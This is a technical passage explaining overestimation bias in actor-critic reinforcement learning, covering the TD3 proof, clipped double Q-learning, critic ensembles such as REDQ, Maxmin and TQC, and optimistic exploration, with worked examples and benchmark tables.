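DDPG has no maximum in its target, because the actor outputs only one action for the next state. But training has already moved the actor toward actions with high estimates, so the selection happens there instead. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this also leads to overestimation, under certain premises. Their proof compares two small updates that start from the same policy. One follows the slope of the critic and produces a policy π_critic. The other follows the slope of the true Q-value, which no learner knows, and produces a reference policy π_true. Averaged over states, the values satisfy

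$$\hat{Q}(\pi_{\text{critic}}) \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_{\text{critic}})$$

The first inequality holds because the critic's estimate rises fastest along the critic's slope, and the last holds because the true value rises fastest along the true slope. The middle one is an assumption about the critic. Together they imply that the critic's estimate for the actor's new policy is at least its true value. Smith and Winkler's proof has the same structure, with the truly best option in place of the reference policy.

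In an invented example, an action consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*. Its true value is *x*, but the critic's estimate is *x* + *y*. The actor starts at (0, 0) and takes a step of length 0.1. A step along the true slope would lead to (0.1, 0), where the estimate and the true value are both 0.1. The actor follows the critic's slope instead and reaches about (0.07, 0.07), where the estimate is 0.14 and the true value is 0.07. The critic's estimates are correct at (0, 0) and (0.1, 0), but its estimate for the action the actor reaches is too high by 0.07.

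The proof requires small steps because a slope predicts values only near the point where it was measured. After a long step, the actor may overshoot to an action that the critic scores lower than the reference policy's action, in which case the first inequality fails. The last inequality can fail in a similar way.

It also requires the two steps to be equally long, so Fujimoto and colleagues normalize both gradients to the same length, which standard DDPG doesn't do. For unnormalized gradients, they prove the result under the stronger condition that the critic is right on average for every policy along a stretch from the current policy toward the reference policy.

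The remaining premise is that the critic's estimates aren't already too low, on average, at the reference policy. If the critic in the example scored every action 0.2 lower, its slope and the actor's step would stay the same, but its estimate for the new action would be −0.06, below the true value of 0.07. A critic that scores low enough can therefore avoid overestimation even though the actor still exploits its errors.

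If any premise fails, overestimation may still occur, but the proof no longer guarantees it. The proof also doesn't establish how large the overestimation will be. To measure it in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million steps on Hopper and Walker2d, simulated robots that learn to move on one leg and two legs, respectively. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes under the current policy, starting from states in the replay buffer. The estimates were clearly higher than the returns for both robots.

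Double DQN's remedy did little to reduce overestimation in actor-critic learning. An actor trained by small gradient steps changes slowly, so the current critic and its lagging copy remain too similar to give independent estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues then tried the original form of Double Q-learning, with two actors and two critics, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The two critics shared a replay buffer and used each other's estimates as targets, so their errors weren't independent. Fujimoto and colleagues instead took the smaller of two critics' estimates.

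### The loop between actor and critic

A small overestimate can become serious because the critic trains on its own estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a bootstrapped estimate equals the expected return plus the discounted sum of the errors that remain after updates. If each estimate is 0.01 above its target on average and γ is 0.99, the total overestimate is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. The actor then moves toward the actions whose estimated values rose most, and its new choices enter the next round of targets.

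They tested how much this loop matters on Hopper by training the critic with either a fixed policy or an actor that kept learning from the critic's estimates. They also varied how quickly the target network followed the critic. With a fixed policy, the estimates settled at similar values at every speed, although they fluctuated more when the target network didn't lag at all. With a learning actor, a fast target network made the estimates diverge wildly.

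This supports the idea that the actor and critic amplify each other's errors. But the actor's bias toward high estimates may not be the only cause, because a learning actor also changes which actions the critic must evaluate. A fairer comparison would include an actor that changes just as quickly but isn't trained to maximize the critic's estimates.

Later measurements show that the damage varies by task. Hwang and Hong (2025), in *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods*, trained DDPG on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and found target values far above those of the other algorithms they tried. DDPG's average score was 303, compared with 3,541 for a version that used the smaller of two critics' estimates. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, plain DDPG outscored that version, 11,661 to 10,279. Hwang and Hong reported value estimates only for Ant, so it is unclear whether DDPG overestimated less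 on HalfCheetah or its overestimates did less harm.

The size of the bias is hard to predict even within one algorithm. In *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2023) measured it over ten runs of two variants of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm with a stochastic actor. The bias varied between tasks, between stages of training, and even between runs that differed only in their random seed. They concluded that no fixed correction could cancel it throughout training.

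### Equal and unequal bias

A critic can greatly overestimate values and still produce a good policy. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the highest-scoring action stays the same. The critic's slope with respect to the action is also unchanged, so a DDPG actor receives the same updates. For an actor that learns from sampled actions, a constant error acts like the baseline described earlier, adding noise to the updates without changing their average. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that DQN learned to play Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its policy's value.

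Bias usually varies across states, because taking the maximum adds more in some than in others. Suppose an agent can go left, to a state with a single action worth 1, or right, to a state with ten actions worth 0.5 each. Each estimate has an independent error drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The single estimate on the left averages 1, while the highest of the ten on the right averages 0.5 + 0.82 = 1.32. With γ = 0.99 and no reward for the move itself, going left appears to be worth 0.99 and going right 1.31, although going right is really worth 0.50. The agent learns to prefer the worse direction even though every estimate in the two later states was unbiased.

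The end of an episode creates the same kind of imbalance. An agent can know that nothing follows it, so the value of ending stays at zero while the other estimates rise. In roulette, Q-learning overvalued all the bets almost equally, with a spread of only 4 cents, so the bias barely affected the choice between bets. But the value of walking away stayed at $0, so an agent that followed its estimates would never leave the table.

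The average overestimate is therefore a poor measure of harm. A bias of 20 shared by every action is harmless, but a bias of 0.5 on a single action can change the policy. Comparing a critic's estimates with actual returns shows whether the estimates are too high, but only comparing the errors across actions shows whether they lead the actor to choose worse actions.

Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that uneven overestimates do not encourage useful exploration the way deliberate exploration bonuses do. A bonus raises the value of actions the agent is uncertain about, whereas overestimation appears after the critic has updated a value, when the estimate looks reliable.

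### Values that diverge for other reasons

Off-policy learning with function approximation can also make a critic's values grow without any selection, as in Murphy's seven-state example, where the policy never changes.

Van Hasselt and colleagues considered this as an explanation for the unstable learning in Asterix and Wizard of Wor. They rejected it because Double DQN learned much more stably with the same network, the same kind of replay buffer and the same settings. This is a strong argument, since the two algorithms differ only in how they compute the target. It isn't conclusive, because Double DQN's target also tends to be lower, and lower targets could slow the growth of the critic's value estimates whatever caused it.

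Overestimation may also come from training many times on little data. Updating the networks several times per environment step makes better use of scarce data, but the critic then fits the same few transitions repeatedly, against targets that change with its own parameters, before new experience can correct it.

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, studied overestimation with 64 versions of SAC on 14 simulated robot tasks, using either 2 or 16 updates per step. Overestimation was highest in the hardest tasks, in which a simulated dog must trot or run. These tasks also had exploding gradients, which made the updates to the critic extremely large, especially with 16 updates per step. Overestimation was the measure most closely related to an agent's score in the other tasks, but in the dog tasks the size of the critic's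 gradients was more closely related to the score. Nauman and colleagues suggest that overestimation predicts performance well only after more basic problems with training the network are under control.

They also found that normalizing the signals inside the critic reduced overestimation more than pessimistic targets did. The actor can still favor actions with high estimates under normalization, so this suggests that much of the overestimation came from unstable training and not from selection alone. Alternatively, normalization may have made the critic's errors smaller and smoother, which left the actor less to exploit. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

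One way to distinguish the effect of selection from a general failure of training is to stop training the actor and let the critic continue. If the values still diverge, selection can't be what keeps them growing. Another is to compare the critic's errors on the actor's preferred actions with its errors on ordinary actions from the replay buffer. Selection should make the errors worse on the preferred actions, whereas a general failure should inflate both. The comparison works best early in training, because bootstrapping gradually spreads the overestimates from the actor's preferred actions to the actions that lead to them.

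## Clipped double Q-learning and ensembles of critics

Fujimoto and colleagues built their remedy for overestimation into TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). TD3 changes DDPG in three ways. It uses two critics, adds a little noise to the action in the target, and updates the actor less often than the critics. The change to two critics is called clipped double Q-learning, and many other algorithms have adopted it without the other two changes.

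### The TD3 target step by step

For each stored transition (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*), a lagging copy of the actor chooses an action for *s′*. TD3 adds random noise η to that action, and lagging copies of both critics score the result. The smaller score goes into the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} \hat{Q}_i\big(s',\, \pi(s') + \eta\big)$$

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the two critics value the next action at 50 and 47. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 47 = 47.53, whereas DDPG, with only the critic that gave 50, would have used 50.5. Both critics are then trained toward 47.53. The actor follows the gradient of only one critic, *Q̂*₁.

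Because the actor has been trained to raise *Q̂*₁, that critic's score for the actor's choice is probably too high, and Fujimoto and colleagues treat it as an approximate upper bound on the true value. There is then no reason to believe a higher score from *Q̂*₂, but a lower one means that *Q̂*₁ has probably overestimated. The target therefore uses the lower of the two scores, so it can never be higher than it would have been with *Q̂*₁ alone.

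Ordinary Double Q-learning would always take the value from *Q̂*₂, which works if the two critics' errors are independent. In TD3 they aren't, because both critics learn from the same replay buffer and, to save computation, train toward the same target. Any error in that target reaches both critics, which differ mainly in their random initial weights. Where the buffer holds few transitions near an action, both must extrapolate from the same few points and may well err in the same direction.

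The critics can also drift too far apart. Shao, You and colleagues (2020), in *GRAC*, observed that the gap sometimes grew dramatically, and suggested that this happens because the actor maximizes only *Q̂*₁. A large gap leaves at least one critic far from the shared target, which causes large, destabilizing updates. They instead consider two candidate actions for the next state, one from the actor and one from a search for actions that *Q̂*₂ rates highly. For each candidate, they take the smaller of the two critics' scores, then use the larger result in the target.

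**Target smoothing.** The noise η comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at ±0.5. Over many updates, the target averages the critic's scores for a small neighborhood of actions, so a narrow peak at one action counts for less. In the earlier example of a critic with the error 0.1 sin(10*a*), averaging over this noise shrinks the ripple from 0.1 to about 0.013. The drawback is that the true value −*a*² also averages about 0.04 lower over the neighborhood than at its center. Fujimoto and colleagues expect such targets to favor actions that remain good when slightly disturbed.

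**Delayed actor updates.** TD3 updates the actor and the lagging copies once every two critic updates. The critics' errors can then shrink before they affect the actor. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to reduce errors further, but kept it at two because an actor with too few updates would hardly learn.

### The bias of a minimum

A simple case shows how much taking the minimum changes the target. Suppose a state has *k* equally good actions, and each critic's estimate for each action has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the action with the highest *Q̂*₁ estimate. The results below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured on a real algorithm.

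Let *E*ₖ be the average of the highest of *k* such errors. *Q̂*₁ is then too high by *E*ₖ on average at the chosen action. *Q̂*₂ had no part in the choice, so its average error there is zero. For the minimum, call the two errors *M* and *Y*. The smaller and the larger of two numbers always add up to the same total as the numbers themselves, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(M,Y)] = \mathbb{E}[M] + \mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[\max(M,Y)] = E_k - E_{k+1}$$

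The last step holds because *M* is the largest of *k* errors, so the larger of *M* and *Y* is the largest of *k* + 1 errors.

| Equally good actions *k* | *Q̂*₁ alone | *Q̂*₂ alone | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.56 |
| 2 | +0.56 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| 3 | +0.85 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| 10 | +1.54 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

With independent errors, the minimum is always too low on average. The underestimate is largest when there is only one action, because *Q̂*₁ then has no upward bias for the minimum to correct. With many actions, *Q̂*₁ is nearly always higher than *Q̂*₂, so the minimum is nearly always *Q̂*₂.

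Fujimoto and colleagues consider this underestimation much less harmful than overestimation, because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so doesn't reinforce them. That argument concerns the actor's choices, but the critic's targets still contain the low estimates, because the minimum lowers the score of whatever action the actor picks. If every update introduces new errors of the same kind, the bias settles at γ*c*/(1 − γ), as it did for overestimates. With three actions and γ = 0.99, *Q̂*₁ alone would end up 84 too high and the minimum 18 too low.

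These results change considerably when the two critics' errors are correlated. The next table shows the results for different correlations between their errors at the same action, with errors at different actions still independent.

| Correlation between critics | *Q̂*₂ alone, *k* = 3 | Minimum, *k* = 3 | Minimum, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | +0.42 | +0.22 | −0.40 |
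| 0.9 | +0.76 | +0.62 | −0.18 |
| 1 | +0.85 | +0.85 | 0.00 |

With three equally good actions, the minimum of the two critics is right on average when their errors have a correlation of about a quarter. At higher correlations it overestimates, and two identical critics offer no protection. The same formula can therefore be too pessimistic in one state and too optimistic in another. The table also shows why Fujimoto and colleagues wanted the minimum. When the critics are correlated, taking the value from *Q̂*₂ alone leaves more of the overestimate in place.

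Jiang, Xie and Yang (2021), in *Action Candidate Based Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks*, tried to reduce the underestimation in clipped double Q-learning. A double estimate is already too low on average when the actions differ in value, and clipping lowers it further. Their method shortlists the *K* actions that one critic scores highest and lets the second critic choose among them. The target is the first critic's value for the chosen action, capped at the second critic's highest estimate. They proved that a shorter list reduces the underestimation, while the cap prevents the estimate from exceeding the ordinary maximum. The user still has to choose *K*, which sets the compromise between underestimation and overestimation.

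### What the ablation found

Fujimoto and colleagues removed TD3's changes one at a time to find out which mattered, training each version for a million steps with 10 random seeds. They also tested actor-critic versions of Double Q-learning and Double DQN that used TD3's smoothing, delay, network architecture and settings. The scores below are average returns over the last 10 evaluations.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
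|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Double Q-learning version | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN version | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Without the minimum over its two critics, TD3 scored about 80 percent lower on Ant and over 40 percent lower on Hopper and Walker2d, but slightly higher on HalfCheetah. Double Q-learning scored lower than full TD3 on all four robots. Double DQN scored lower on three but had the highest score of any version on HalfCheetah.

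In a separate test, Fujimoto and colleagues added only the minimum to a version of DDPG with TD3's architecture and settings. Ant's score rose from 564 to 3,819 and Walker2d's from 2,362 to 3,979. Hopper's score barely changed, from 1,062 to 1,134, so the minimum seems to help there only in combination with the other changes. HalfCheetah's score fell from 8,401 to 6,470.

The gain on Ant is far too large to be luck. The minimum raised TD3's score there by more than 3,000 points, while the standard deviation of its best average score between runs was about 1,000. Removing the minimum from TD3 raised its score slightly on HalfCheetah, which could easily be chance, since the standard deviation between runs was about 860. But adding the minimum to DDPG lowered its score there by a larger amount, and in Hwang and Hong's later results, plain DDPG beat the version with the minimum on HalfCheetah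 and lost badly on Ant. The minimum therefore probably does lower scores on HalfCheetah, and one possible reason is that it reduces exploration.

The ablation compares scores, so it doesn't show how the minimum helps. Fujimoto and colleagues showed separately that taking the minimum greatly reduced overestimation on Hopper and Walker2d. They also pointed out a side effect that could improve scores by itself. The minimum gives higher values to states where the critics' estimates are less noisy, which steers the actor toward those states.

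### The minimum as a lower confidence bound

That side effect is the main purpose of a lower confidence bound, which scores an action by the average of several estimates minus a multiple of their spread:

$$\text{LCB}(s,a) = \mu(s,a) - \beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

Here μ is the mean of the critics' estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and β sets the amount of pessimism. Clipped double Q-learning takes the smaller of two estimates, which is exactly the lower confidence bound with β = 1 and the uncertainty estimated from just two numbers. For example, the scores of 50 and 47 have a mean of 48.5, and each lies 1.5 from it, so their standard deviation is 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 from the mean gives 47, the smaller score.

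For more than two critics the match holds only on average. If *N* critics have independent normal errors with a true standard deviation of σ, the smallest estimate for a given action averages

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{i \le N} \hat{Q}_i\Big] = \mu - E_N\,\sigma$$

where μ is now the value around which the estimates scatter. The number *E*ₙ is the same one that measured the overestimate from choosing among *N* actions. Taking the highest of ten actions raises an estimate by 1.54 standard deviations on average, and taking the lowest of ten critics lowers it by as much. The corresponding figures are 0.56 for two critics, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. (The value for two is 0.56 and not 1 because it counts in units of the true standard deviation, which two estimates understate on average.) Adding critics thus makes the minimum more pessimistic, but ever more slowly, and even 100 critics lower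 the estimate by only about 2.5 standard deviations.

Two critics also give a poor measure of uncertainty. If their errors are independent, their estimates have an 11 percent chance of lying within a fifth of a standard deviation of each other. The target then contains almost no penalty, even though the action's value is just as uncertain. A larger ensemble measures the spread more reliably and makes it possible to choose β separately from the number of critics.

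Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, combine both kinds of penalty in a target that takes the minimum and then subtracts α times the critics' standard deviation. For two critics, this equals a lower confidence bound with β = 1 + α. They added the extra penalty to TD3 and to SAC, which has a stochastic actor, and tested both on six simulated robot tasks with five seeds each. With α = 0.2, the average score rose by 18.5 percent over TD3 and 18.8 percent over SAC. The optimizer's curse probably inflates these gains somewhat, because 0.2 was the best of four settings and each run was scored by its best performance. But the average gain was positive at all four settings, so the ordinary minimum seems not to have been pessimistic enough in these tasks.

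Disagreement among critics can reveal only part of their error. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) divides the error of an ensemble's mean into a systematic bias and noise that averages to zero over the randomness in initial weights and training. The critics' spread reflects the noise but not the bias. If all critics overestimate an action by 5, this shared error doesn't change their standard deviation, so any choice of β would subtract the right amount only by accident. The same limitation applies to ensembles of reward models.

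### Maxmin Q-learning, REDQ and TQC

Clipped double Q-learning offers no way to adjust its pessimism. Several later methods add one.

**Maxmin Q-learning**, which Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced for tasks with a limited set of actions, keeps *N* critics. It finds the lowest estimate for each action, and then takes the action for which this lowest estimate is highest. *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (2023) gives the target as

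$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{j \le N} \hat{Q}_j(s',a')$$

Each step updates one critic at random. With *N* = 1 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and more critics lower the target.

TD3 and Maxmin Q-learning take the minimum over critics at different points. TD3's actor learns from one critic, and the other critic can only lower the value of the action the actor has already chosen. Maxmin takes the minimum for each action before choosing, so it can switch to an action that every critic scores highly. For three equally good actions and independent unit normal errors, Maxmin's bias is +0.85 with one critic, +0.13 with two and −0.22 with three, compared with −0.18 for clipped double Q-learning with two. Two critics bring Maxmin's bias closest to zero, but no number of critics removes it exactly.

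Lan and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, some setting of Maxmin removes the bias and gives less variable estimates than Q-learning. In small test environments, Maxmin controlled the bias better than earlier methods, and it scored higher on several benchmarks. They also found that the effect of overestimation on learning speed depends on the environment, so the least biased setting may not learn fastest.

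*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced **REDQ**, a method for learning from as little experience as possible. REDQ updates the networks many times after each step in the environment. Such frequent updates increase overestimation, as *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, so REDQ trains ten critics, draws two of them at random for each update, and uses the smaller of their estimates in a target that all ten share.

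In REDQ, the number of critics drawn determines how pessimistic the target is, and the size of the ensemble determines how noisy it is. With independent errors, the lower of two randomly drawn estimates for a given action is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low, whether the ensemble has two critics or ten. The minimum of all ten would be 1.54 standard deviations too low. Over many draws of two from ten critics, the lowest critic sets the target 20 percent of the time and the highest never does, so the target depends on nearly the whole ensemble rather than on two particular networks. Murphy notes that REDQ resembles clipped double Q-learning when the ensemble has two critics and both are drawn.

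Chen and colleagues reported that REDQ performed at least as well as a leading model-based algorithm on MuJoCo, the physics simulator used for the robot tasks described above. A model-based algorithm also learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, which usually lets it learn from less experience. REDQ doesn't learn such a model, and it used fewer parameters and less time. The result depends on the combination of many updates, the ensemble and the random minimum, so it isn't evidence for the minimum alone. REDQ also takes more computation than TD3 or SAC because it trains ten critics many times per step.

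**TQC**, or truncated quantile critics, adjusts pessimism in smaller steps. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) uses critics that predict the distribution of returns, not just its average. Each critic outputs numbers, called atoms, that estimate different quantiles of the return. TQC pools the atoms from all its critics, sorts them, drops a fixed number of the largest, and builds the target from the rest.

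Suppose one critic outputs atoms at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and another outputs atoms at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 14. Both sets average 6, so clipped double Q-learning, which takes the lower average, would use 6. TQC pools the atoms and drops the highest ones. Dropping one lowers the average to 5.1, and dropping two lowers it to 4.5. With more atoms, removing each one changes the average by less, so TQC can make finer adjustments than a method that can only add or remove whole critics.

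The example also shows that TQC doesn't measure the same uncertainty as an ensemble's disagreement. An action with an inherently random outcome, like buying a lottery ticket, has widely spread atoms even if every critic predicts the odds exactly, so TQC lowers its estimated value. The 2020 paper presents this as a strength, and as the first use of the environment's randomness to control overestimation. It reports that dropping atoms controls the bias and that having several critics raises scores further. But *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that TQC is sensitive to how many atoms it drops and that the best number differs between environments.

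### When the bound and the posterior mean disagree

Smith and Winkler proposed countering the optimizer's curse by ranking options by their posterior means, which combine each estimate with a prior belief. A lower confidence bound also penalizes noisy estimates, and the two methods often agree, but they can disagree when the prior is optimistic.

Take an estimate of 1.0 with a noise of 0.2 and an estimate of 1.3 with a noise of 1. When the prior had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the posterior means were 0.96 and 0.65, which favored the precise estimate. Now suppose that the prior mean is 2:

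| Estimate | Noise | Posterior mean | Lower confidence bound, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 2 − 1.0/1.04 = 1.04 | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 2 − 0.7/2 = 1.65 | 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3 |

The posterior mean is now higher for the noisy option, while the bound is still higher for the precise one. Both estimates are below the prior mean. The precise estimate is strong evidence that its option is below average, but the noisy estimate may be low just by chance. The bound doesn't use the prior and only subtracts a penalty for noise. For these two estimates, the posterior mean is higher for the precise option only if the prior mean is below about 0.68, whereas the bound is higher for that option whenever β is above 0.375.

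If the prior is right, choosing by the bound gives up 1.65 − 1.04 = 0.61 on average. If the true prior mean is 0 and someone wrongly assumes 2, choosing by the posterior mean gives up 0.96 − 0.65 = 0.31. Using the bound therefore amounts to assuming that options with uncertain values tend to be worse than they look, so it is not a neutral correction for the optimizer's curse.

That assumption is often reasonable for a critic, because an actor trained on its scores has already moved toward actions the critic overrates, and random actions are rarely good for a robot that has learned to walk. We also have no reason to trust a neural network's prior. But where untried actions are often better than familiar ones, an actor trained on the bound will avoid them because their values are uncertain.

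### How recent systems combine their critics

The plain minimum of two critics is still in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as the standard target for SAC, on the grounds that underestimation may slow the actor's improvement, while overestimation can drive the actor toward actions that only appear to have high value. According to Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), SAC's actor also learns from the smaller of the two estimates, so the minimum affects it directly.

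Systems with more critics combine them in different ways. *GEM* (2026), a method for offline learning, takes the minimum over its whole ensemble, the most pessimistic of these choices. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. The agent has five critics and draws two at random, as REDQ does. This worked slightly better than having only two critics on two harder tasks, a running dog and a walking humanoid, and both versions worked fairly well on the other tasks.

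Wu and colleagues, in *Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method*, train several actors and several critics. They take a chosen quantile of the critics' estimates for each actor's proposed action, then use the median of these values across actors in the target. A low quantile is pessimistic without depending entirely on the lowest estimate. They compared methods on five robot tasks, using the same data-reuse scheme for each. After 300,000 steps, their method was significantly better than TD3 on two tasks and tied on three. Against REDQ, it was significantly better on none, tied on three and worse on two, so their more elaborate rule showed no advantage over REDQ's use of a random pair of critics.

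Some systems average their critics instead of taking the minimum. In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) train robots on long tasks with ten critics and use their plain average as the target. They mention the full minimum and REDQ's random pair as alternatives, but found that the average worked consistently well. Averaging provides some protection because it reduces noise. If an agent chooses among three equally good actions by the mean of ten independent critics instead of one, the overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.27. Averaging can't turn the overestimate into an underestimate, as the minimum can, but it also can't remove errors that the critics share.

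VADAR also makes the average less risky by capping every target at a fixed multiple of the reward for completing the task, which stops overestimates from growing without limit. No true value can exceed that reward, because it is a small positive number and every earlier step gives −1. The success of a plain average in this setting is therefore weak evidence that it would be safe in tasks where nobody knows the highest possible value.

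Schoch and Ryll (2026), in *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies*, also use an average, but they respond to disagreement differently. Their robot controller plans a few steps ahead with a model of its own movements and relies on a learned critic for what comes later. They warn that such a planner will immediately exploit the critic's errors. Their critic has several output heads, and at each update one randomly chosen head learns from the average of the others. When the controller acts, it multiplies the critic's influence on the plan by

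$$e^{-\kappa\sigma}$$

where σ is the heads' disagreement and κ is a constant set by hand. With κ = 1, a disagreement of 1 reduces the critic's influence to 37 percent, and a disagreement of 3 reduces it to 5 percent. The controller doesn't assume that an uncertain action is bad. It gives the critic less weight and relies more on its own model, an option that an agent without such a model doesn't have.

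## What pessimism costs when the agent can explore

Fujimoto and colleagues defend taking the smaller of two critics' estimates by arguing that the actor avoids undervalued actions, so the error doesn't spread. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, argue that this avoidance is a problem, because the agent collects no data about the undervalued action and the estimate stays too low.

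### An undervalued action and an overvalued one

In an invented example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions in the same state. The familiar action always gives a reward of 5, which the agent knows. The other gives 8, but the critic estimates it at 4. If the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, it never tries the better one and gets 3 less reward than it could on every step.

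Now suppose that the unfamiliar action gives a reward of 2 and the critic estimates it at 9. The agent tries it, receives 2, and moves the estimate halfway toward the reward, to 5.5. That is still above 5, so the agent tries again, and the estimate drops to 3.75. The agent then returns permanently to the familiar action. Because of the overestimate, it has lost 3 on each of two steps, or 6 in total. With the underestimate, the agent loses the same amount in the first two steps and keeps losing reward after that.

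Random exploration can correct an estimate that is too low. If the agent picks one of the two actions at random on a tenth of its steps, it tries the better one about once in 20 steps. One try raises the estimate from 4 to 6, and the agent switches to that action. But a robot's actions are continuous, and TD3 explores by adding a little noise to the actor's choice. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the better action is 0.5 away, the noise moves the action that far in the right direction about once in 3.5 million steps.

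The example favors optimism in one respect, because the reward is immediate and doesn't depend on the critic. In a longer task, bootstrapping carries errors back from later states, so the agent must correct later estimates before earlier ones. Meanwhile, the actor keeps moving toward newly overestimated actions. Whether overestimation or underestimation does more harm depends on whether new data corrects overestimates faster than bootstrapping spreads them.

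Ciosek and colleagues describe a problem they call pessimistic underexploration in SAC, whose actor is a normal distribution over actions with a learned mean and spread. If the smaller of the two critics' estimates has a false peak, the actor's mean moves to the peak and its spread shrinks, because actions further away score lower. The agent would have to sample those actions to discover that the peak is false. Ciosek and colleagues report evidence of this on Ant. SAC's objective includes a bonus for randomness, which keeps the spread from shrinking to zero but doesn't make the agent explore more around a false peak.

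They also point out that actions sampled from a normal distribution are equally likely to fall on either side of its mean. The actor reached its current mean in small steps from one side, where its earlier versions have already explored, so many of the samples on that side give the critic little new information.

### Exploring by an upper bound

Ciosek and colleagues' Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) trains the critic and the learned policy on pessimistic values, but uses a second policy solely to collect data. This second policy favors actions with a high upper confidence bound, which is the mean of the critics' estimates plus a multiple of their standard deviation.

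Suppose both critics score the current action at 10, but one scores a nearby action at 12 and the other at 6. The smaller estimate falls from 10 to 6, so the learned policy stays where it is. The upper bound, set at the mean plus one standard deviation, rises from 10 to 12, so the exploration policy shifts toward the nearby action. The resulting data shows which critic was closer.

OAC limits how far the exploration policy can lean. For a single action variable with a spread of *s*, the exploration policy has the same spread and a mean of

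$$\mu_{\text{explore}} = \mu_{\text{learned}} \pm s\sqrt{2\delta}$$

where the sign follows the slope of the upper bound. The constant δ caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With δ = 0.5, the shift is one standard deviation. The cap keeps the agent out of drastic actions that could end an episode, and it keeps the policy in the region where the slope is informative. It also limits the cure. If pessimism has already shrunk the learned policy's spread to 0.01, the exploration policy can shift by only 0.01.

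OAC is built on SAC, so comparing the two is a reasonable test of the exploration policy. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) compares them over a million steps with ten seeds. OAC scored 39 percent higher on Ant (4,761 against 3,421) and 29 percent higher on Hopper (2,896 against 2,237). The two were nearly level on Humanoid, and OAC was 4 percent lower on Walker2d. TD3, which has no directed exploration, beat both on Hopper with 3,390. The gain on Ant is consistent with underexploration there, but directed exploration isn't needed on every task.

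*Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) removes the cap on the exploration policy and instead corrects the learned policy's updates for the mismatch with the exploration data. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies optimistic exploration to tasks with a limit on safety cost. Its exploration policy uses an upper bound for the reward and a lower bound for the safety cost. Optimism about the safety cost lets the agent find good actions near the limit, but some of the actions it tries may exceed it.

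### The best level of pessimism differs by task

Moskovitz and colleagues also trained one algorithm at two fixed levels of pessimism. The optimistic version used the average of two critics' estimates, which is still likely to be too high. The pessimistic version used a value slightly below the lower estimate, or about 46.4 for estimates of 50 and 47. The optimistic version did better on HalfCheetah, and the pessimistic one did better on Hopper.

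Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, tested five levels in nine environments, with five seeds each. His algorithm, STAC, has one critic, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for its own training target. The standard deviation covers the randomness of a single step, including the effect of the changing actor on the target. STAC subtracts β times this number in both the critic's target and the actor's objective. Here are six of the nine environments, with the final scores for each β:

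| Environment | β = 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |
| LunarLander | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |
| Ant | 5,264 | 7,083 | 6,907 | 6,246 | 4,834 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 | 8,278 | 7,587 | 6,931 |
| Walker2d | 4,299 | 6,306 | 5,842 | 5,795 | 5,539 |
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |

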